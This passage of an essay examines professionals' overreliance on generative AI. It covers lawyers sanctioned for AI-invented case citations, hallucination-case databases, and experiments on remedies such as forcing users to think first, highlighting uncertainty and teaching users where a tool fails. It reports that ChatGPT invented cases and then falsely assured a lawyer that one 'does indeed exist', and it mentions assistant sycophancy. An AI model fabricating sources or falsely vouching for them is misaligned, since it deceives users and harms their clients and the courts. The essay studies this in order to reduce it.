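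Schwartz tried to check ChatGPT's cases. He found two on Fastcase but could not find *Varghese*. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who could appear in the federal court, read the brief for style and signed it without reading any of the cases. Two weeks after Mata's lawyers filed the brief, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. The court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they handed in ChatGPT's excerpts. At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

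At the hearing, Schwartz said he had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". When he could not find a case, he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. A search engine can miss a case or return the wrong one, but it does not invent one. Because Schwartz thought ChatGPT worked the same way, he blamed failed searches on gaps in Fastcase, which made his check useless.

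Schwartz's account is unusually direct evidence that a mistaken belief can lead a professional to rely on bad output, but he had a reason to give it. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he could impose sanctions only if the lawyers had acted in bad faith, so an honest mistake was the obvious defence. Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that he still trusted ChatGPT until May, long after the other side and the court had failed to find the cases, as "highly dubious". It is easier to believe that Schwartz trusted it at the time of the original brief, since a lawyer who knew the cases were fake would expect his opponents to look them up.

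Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT could not invent cases was only one cause of the fake citations, and the ruling does not trace that belief to OpenAI's advertising. Schwartz also lacked a good research service and was working outside his field. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years, rather than on ChatGPT. Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges named in the fake decisions. He noted that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March.

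### Counting the court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in spring 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By late November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

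Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, published a more detailed breakdown of Charlotin's database from a copy downloaded on 12 October 2026. It then held 2,184 decisions from dozens of countries, 1,492 of them (68 per cent) from the United States. Charlotin finds American cases more easily because court information there is more accessible, so this share does not show that American lawyers are more careless.

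In the American cases, 885 entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that people without a lawyer cannot use commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. Their mistakes say little about how well professionals check their work. But the number of entries involving lawyers has also risen steeply:

| Year | US entries involving lawyers |
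|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) shows a similar mix in a smaller British collection that includes suspected and disputed cases. People representing themselves made up 64 per cent of his entries and lawyers 18 per cent, with the rest mixed or unclear.

Most entries do not record a heavy penalty. Vaquill found that, of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 were marked as leading to a professional sanction and 158 gave a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The largest sum was about $110,000, in an Oregon case, though these sums can include the other side's legal fees. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. That month a Canadian lawyer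 had to pay a professional regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

The growth may have stopped. Robert gives quarterly totals for 2026 of 462, 435 and 376, followed by 117 in the first part of the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The most recent figures are probably incomplete because some decisions take time to reach him. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) also cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. The test does not cover the strongest models of late 2026, and a newer model may also do better inside a product that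 searches real cases.

A change in the type of error could also lower the count. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit as observing in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. Those errors are harder to spot than an invented case.

### A specialised tool and an elite firm

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. About 90 per cent of the firms had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so these figures do not show that they make such mistakes more often than large ones. Two cases from 2026 show that the mistakes also happen with specialised tools and at famous firms.

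Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, represented a man appealing against his sentence for drug offences. A member of Howe's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the owner of Westlaw, to create a first draft. Howe then worked on it for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file he submitted was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

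In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found that a brief by the lawyer, Howe, contained three fabricated quotations, although all the authorities the judges questioned were real. The brief also claimed that an earlier court had reversed a longer sentence on similar facts, when it had actually upheld the sentence. A search that only confirmed that each case existed would have missed these errors. The judges removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again.

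Howe told the court that he was "not familiar" with CoCounsel and had not adequately checked the draft. He did not say how accurate he had thought the tool was. His case clearly shows overreliance, but Howe's statements, unlike Schwartz's testimony, do not establish that an inflated belief caused it. Howe may have expected few errors, or he may have had no opinion and been short of time.

In the second case, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026 with several inaccurate citations and misquotations of the US Bankruptcy Code (Global Legal Post, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*). Lawyers from an opposing firm found the errors. In a letter to the judge, a senior partner apologised and said that staff had not followed the firm's policies on AI. Mukunda (2026),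 in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, adds that a second review also failed.

The title of Mukunda's article is an overstatement. One bad motion shows that a well-resourced firm can miss AI errors, but not how many good documents the firm has produced with AI. The motion is evidence against the idea that only careless lawyers in small offices get caught.

### Consultants' reports and a judge's opinion

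In 2025 Deloitte delivered a A$439,000 report to an Australian government department about a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. According to the newsletter dustincoledata, the report cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed made-up quotations to a federal judge. A university researcher noticed the errors after the report was published. That October, Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o tool, but did not say that AI had caused the errors.

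The government and Deloitte maintained that the report's recommendations still stood. They may have been right, since the recommendations could rest on other evidence. But a client pays a firm like Deloitte partly to avoid checking the evidence itself, and a reader who finds one invented paper has good reason to doubt the rest.

Other large accounting and consulting firms had similar trouble in 2026. According to dustincoledata, EY withdrew a report in May after 16 of its 27 citations turned out to be fabricated, misattributed or broken, and KPMG withdrew one in June after an outside analysis could confirm only five of its 45 citations. The KPMG report was itself about AI, as Hale (2026) notes in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of…*. Some of the faulty references may not have come from AI, since links can break after publication and people misattributed sources long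 before ChatGPT.

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) discusses the incident. Neals later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission and that the opinion had not gone through the usual review. He may have signed it without any belief about what ChatGPT could do, because he did not know that anyone had used it.

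### What incidents can show

In every confirmed case, an error got past the people who should have caught it. This has happened in large and small firms, with both general chatbots and legal products. The error rate can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody counts the documents that professionals prepare with AI and get right.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, roughly estimates one incident per 41,000 American cases. It divides about 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023 by the 955 or so known American incidents. Clio acknowledges that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, since some go unnoticed. A bigger problem is that many of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI, and a lawyer deciding how closely to check a draft needs the error rate for work done with AI.

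Charlotin does not consider invented citations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. His view is more credible because he has developed a tool that checks references and would profit from a more alarming conclusion. But invented citations can still be serious for someone like Howe's client, even if they are rare across the courts.

The growth in cases is just as hard to interpret. More lawyers now use AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates (students working there for the summer) used it at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers also know what to look for. A hypothetical comparison shows how the count could soar while the tools and their users improved:

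| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Filings with invented material | 100 | 250 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors that courts notice | 10% | 60% |
| Cases in the database | 10 | 150 |

The count rises fifteenfold even though the error rate halves. In late 2025, eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the growth, because better detection would also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But Charlotin's database lists court decisions, so if a judge accepted a fake citation in 2023 without comment, there is no decision about it to find now. Likewise, the recent fall in cases could mean fewer errors or errors that are harder to notice.

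Incidents are also poor evidence about the role of hype. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers named a tool, and comparing a lawyer's belief with a tool's measured capability requires knowing which tool it was. Pfefferkorn writes that in many of her cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results, which is consistent with Schwartz's testimony. But she does not give a number, and other lawyers facing sanctions have the same reason as Schwartz to plead ignorance.

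Ibrahim and colleagues looked beyond the courts and analysed 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving all kinds of AI. They gave three language models the title and description of each report, with identical instructions to identify cases in which people had relied on AI without adequate checking. The instructions excluded cases such as deepfake scams, in which the victims did not know they were dealing with AI. A report counted as overreliance only if all three models classified it that way, and 147 reports, or 11 per cent, met this standard.

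One of the researchers then labelled 100 of the reports by hand, without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them on 78. The researcher confirmed about 70 per cent of the models' overreliance labels. The sample was meant to contain 50 reports with that label and 50 without it, but the published results imply 37 and 63, so at least one of these splits is wrong.

If the published results are right, the models correctly labelled 26 of the 37 and missed 11 cases of overreliance among the 63. If those proportions held across the whole database, there would be about 103 correct labels and 208 missed cases, or around 311 cases of overreliance in all (26/37 × 147 + 11/63 × 1,192). The true number could therefore be about twice the published one. Ibrahim and colleagues consider their labels good enough to describe broad trends, but want more human raters and a larger sample before anyone makes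 stronger claims.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a rise in overreliance incidents, but AI use was growing at the same time, and they describe overreliance as a sustained share of all reported incidents. The reports also contain little about what people were thinking. The AI Incident Database entry on Howe's case describes the false quotations, the new lawyer and the lost payment, but not his six hours of work on the draft or how reliable he thought CoCounsel was.

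## What reduces overreliance, and at what cost

Comparing Howe's three false quotations with the original decisions would have been quick, and might have spared his client a change of lawyer. Many checks take longer, and a professional can't make them all. If a check is certain to find any error, the earlier rule for when it pays becomes simpler:

chance of an error × loss from an error > cost of the check

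Suppose a tool drafts letters for a law firm, and 5 per cent of them contain a mistake that would cost the firm $2,000. Checking a letter takes $60 of a lawyer's time. The check saves an average of $100 (0.05 × $2,000), so it is worth making. If only 1 per cent of letters contain such a mistake, the check saves $20 on average and costs more than it saves. The break-even point is an error rate of 3 per cent ($60 ÷ $2,000). (The figures are invented, and a court or client may require the check at any error rate.)

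Now suppose the seller advertises 99 per cent accuracy for the tool that gets 5 per cent of letters wrong. A lawyer who believes the advertisement expects a check to save only $20, so she skips it. Over 1,000 letters, the firm saves $60,000 on checking but loses $100,000 to mistakes. A claim of 96 per cent would also be false but would do no harm here, because a lawyer who expected 4 per cent of letters to be wrong would still check them.

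A firm that knows which letters contain most of the errors can lower its total cost by checking only those, rather than all or none. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 letters concern foreign law and contain 41 of the 50 mistakes. Checking those 100 costs $6,000, and the nine mistakes that remain cost $18,000. The total is $24,000, compared with $60,000 for checking every letter.

Some of the remedies researchers have tested try to correct the user's belief about how likely an error is. Others change how much effort checking takes or the user's incentive to do it.

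### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts users to make them think before they accept advice. They have to do part of the checking even if they think it is unnecessary. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea on AI advice with 199 online workers in the United States. For each pictured meal, participants had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which named the wrong ingredient. In some versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In others, participants first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to remove.

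| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The interruptions reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI's suggestion was right, participants' accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, so they probably rejected some correct suggestions too.

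Participants found the interrupting versions more complex, and they tended to handle wrong suggestions best when they liked and trusted the system least. The benefit was clearest in the half of participants who most enjoy demanding thought. Their overreliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent, but they liked the interruptions less. Overreliance in the other half fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could be due to chance.

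A generative tool often produces a long document, so there is no single suggestion to delay. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead attached questions to the plan that many tools now show with a draft. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, with plans and drafts from GPT-4o, in sessions of about an hour. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

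The group given the assumptions question had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, and reported no greater mental load. Ghosh and colleagues call this question the most effective. But the group's overreliance rate was significantly lower than that of only one other group, the one given the what-if question, which overrelied more than any other group, including the one given no question. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a badly chosen question doesn't help than that a good one is better than no question.

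A statistical model in the paper's appendix appears to reverse the main result. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it estimates accuracy at 33 per cent with the assumptions question and 52 per cent with no question. Its accuracy estimates are also higher for the tasks with planted errors, although the raw figures show the opposite. The most likely explanation is that right and wrong answers were swapped in the model. If so, its results support the assumptions question.

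Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the pair did not significantly reduce overreliance. A company that chose a design by asking users which they liked could easily pick the wrong one. In 12 separate interviews, six people preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question and one wanted neither.

### Showing uncertainty

A tool can also show how uncertain its answers are, so that users know which ones to check. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 online workers answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. About half of the advice was wrong. One group saw the advice with an explanation. A second also saw a sentence telling them to verify the advice, and a third saw highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low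 probability. The fourth saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported.

The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| Sentence telling users to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer left unstated | 37% | 42% |

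Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance, and so did leaving the answer unstated. Both also seemed to increase underreliance, though those increases could be due to chance. Only the warning sentence seemed to reduce both overreliance and underreliance, a better result than other research on accuracy warnings would suggest. But participants saw it only a few times in about ten minutes. On a second task, estimating how many objects were in a picture, no remedy improved the overall balance between good and bad reliance.

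Whether a remedy like highlighting is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is right. Take 100 cases where the user and the tool disagree, and assume that the rates in the table stay the same:

- if the tool is right in 50 cases, users make 45 wrong decisions with plain advice and 43 with highlighting
- if the tool is right in 90 cases, they make 36 with plain advice and 47 with highlighting

Highlighting slightly helps users of the bad tool and harms users of the good one. Experiments in which much of the advice is wrong therefore tend to overstate the benefit of any remedy that makes people more suspicious.

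Participants found all three altered forms of advice less helpful than the plain form. Highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate and made participants less confident. One problem may be that the colours showed how probable the model found each word, which can be low because several other words would have done just as well, whether or not the answer is right.

### Explanations and citations

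Explanations can make mistakes easier to find, but people often treat them as a reason to trust the AI. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not improve how well people and AI performed together.

Citations had a similar double effect in Chanda and colleagues' study of dermatology physicians. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the assistant's right answer in 77 per cent of cases when a source appeared to support it and in 34 per cent when none did. But physicians also abandoned more right answers when a source appeared to support the assistant's wrong one.

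Relying on the sources was still reasonable on average. The assistant was right on 93 per cent of questions where most physicians saw a supporting source, and on 66 per cent of the others. In the 219 cases where only the physician or only the assistant had been right, physicians ended with the right answer 70 per cent of the time when they saw a supporting source and 53 per cent when they did not. The comparison was not randomised, so questions with good sources may have been easier. Still, it suggests that removing citations to prevent misplaced confidence could do more harm than good.

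A better change would probably be to link to the exact paragraph of a judgment instead of its first page, so that a busy lawyer could check it faster.

### Teaching users where a tool fails

If lawyers knew that their tool often failed on foreign law, they could save their checking for letters that involve it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why earlier attempts to teach users such patterns had not fully succeeded. Those attempts used software to group similar questions, find the groups where a model was likely to fail and describe them to users.

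Stringham and colleagues found that models have failure patterns that people could learn, but concluded that the automatic methods for finding them need to improve. In their user study, teaching people these patterns had a positive effect on a new measure they proposed, but not on the combined accuracy of people and model. Teaching is promising, but a user who can describe a tool's weaknesses may still accept its mistakes.

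There is less evidence that general courses on AI reduce overreliance. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had taken one, and flawed advice still lowered their scores, NEJM Clinician reports. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented many errors or none. An introduction to prompting did not improve the BCG consultants' choices.

Training in prompting can improve a tool's output without teaching users to check it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after a lesson in prompting. After the lesson, the assistant was less likely to copy a user's wrong ranking, but errors from the conversation still appeared in its advice.

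### Giving people a reason to check

An employer or client can change what a professional gains from checking, without changing the tool. Suppose checking a letter costs a firm $60 and would save $100 in losses from a bad letter, which the firm and its client would otherwise split equally. The firm would save only $50, so it skips the check. A contract that made the firm pay for the whole loss would make the check worthwhile. A manager can also count checking time towards a lawyer's targets, so that she does not fall behind by being careful.

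*Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking is more worthwhile. The principle is sound, but the incentive to check can be too strong. A junior lawyer who expects to lose her job over a single mistake will check every letter, even if the tool makes a serious error in only one letter in 1,000. She may also stop using the tool and write the letters herself, making her own mistakes.

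### Short experiments and long use

None of the remedies described here has been tested on professionals over weeks or months. Buçinca and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes on the task, and Ghosh and colleagues' about an hour. The professionals in the two medical studies answered written questions rather than treating patients.

The October 2026 review by Riva and colleagues includes two longer studies of people using AI at work, the three-month experiment with patent lawyers and a months-long study of a rollout to 5,172 customer-support agents. Both measured the effects of having an AI tool, but neither tested a way to reduce overreliance on it. The review lists added friction, such as cognitive forcing, among the ideas that still need workplace testing.

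Interruptions that make users think at first may, over time, become prompts they dismiss without reading. Riva and colleagues suggest asking for an independent judgment first only from users whose competence falls below a set level, which would spare experts the annoyance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people only where it is likely to improve the decision. Both proposals are sensible, but they require a tool to predict when its user is about to make a mistake, and no experiment here shows that a tool can do this.

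Research on reducing overreliance also covers professional writing poorly. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most remedies are for decisions with right and wrong answers. It found that telling people an AI may have values, a lighter method that does not interrupt their writing, made them rely on it less. This could be useful when a tool might push an opinion, but using less of an AI's text is not an improvement if the text was good.

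### Testing before buying

Regulators act against some inflated claims, but usually after customers have paid. A firm can measure a tool's accuracy itself instead of relying on the seller's figure. The law firm in the example could take letters it finished last year, give the tool the documents the lawyers had at the time, and have lawyers mark the errors in its drafts. The sample should contain routine and difficult letters in their usual proportions. If the firm also recorded each letter's subject, it could see whether the errors cluster in one area, such as foreign law.

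The test has to be fairly large. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below the break-even point of 3 per cent, the firm would need to check 100 drafts and find no errors (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A tool with a true error rate of 1 per cent would pass only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With 300 drafts, the firm could allow three errors, and the same tool would pass about 65 per cent of the time.

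At $60 a draft, the larger test costs $18,000. If it corrects a belief that was costing the firm $40 a letter, it pays for itself after 450 letters. A lawyer who sends 50 such letters a year would do better to keep checking them all, or to share a test with other small firms.

There is little research on whether such trials change how staff use a tool. Riva and colleagues cite a long study of an international service organisation that tried out generative AI in a sandbox, a separate test environment. The organisation learned about the technology's capabilities and risks, but this does not show that its staff later accepted fewer errors.

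The firm should also time the whole job. Suppose a report takes 120 minutes by hand. With the tool, a consultant spends 15 minutes on instructions, 50 on checking and 25 on corrections, so she saves 30 minutes. A demonstration that stopped at the first draft would suggest a saving of 105. If she also has to throw away one draft in five after checking it and write the report by hand, the average saving falls to 11 minutes. (These figures are invented too.)

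A test result applies to one version of a product. The firm should record the date, the product's version and settings, and the underlying model, which a seller can replace without changing the product's name. After an update, the firm can rerun the old letters along with some recent ones. If the error rate has fallen from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the firm can stop checking routine letters and save $40 on each. But lawyers who rely on last year's test will check the wrong letters if the errors now involve filing deadlines instead of foreign law. The firm can reduce this risk by asking for a contract that requires the seller to announce model changes in advance.
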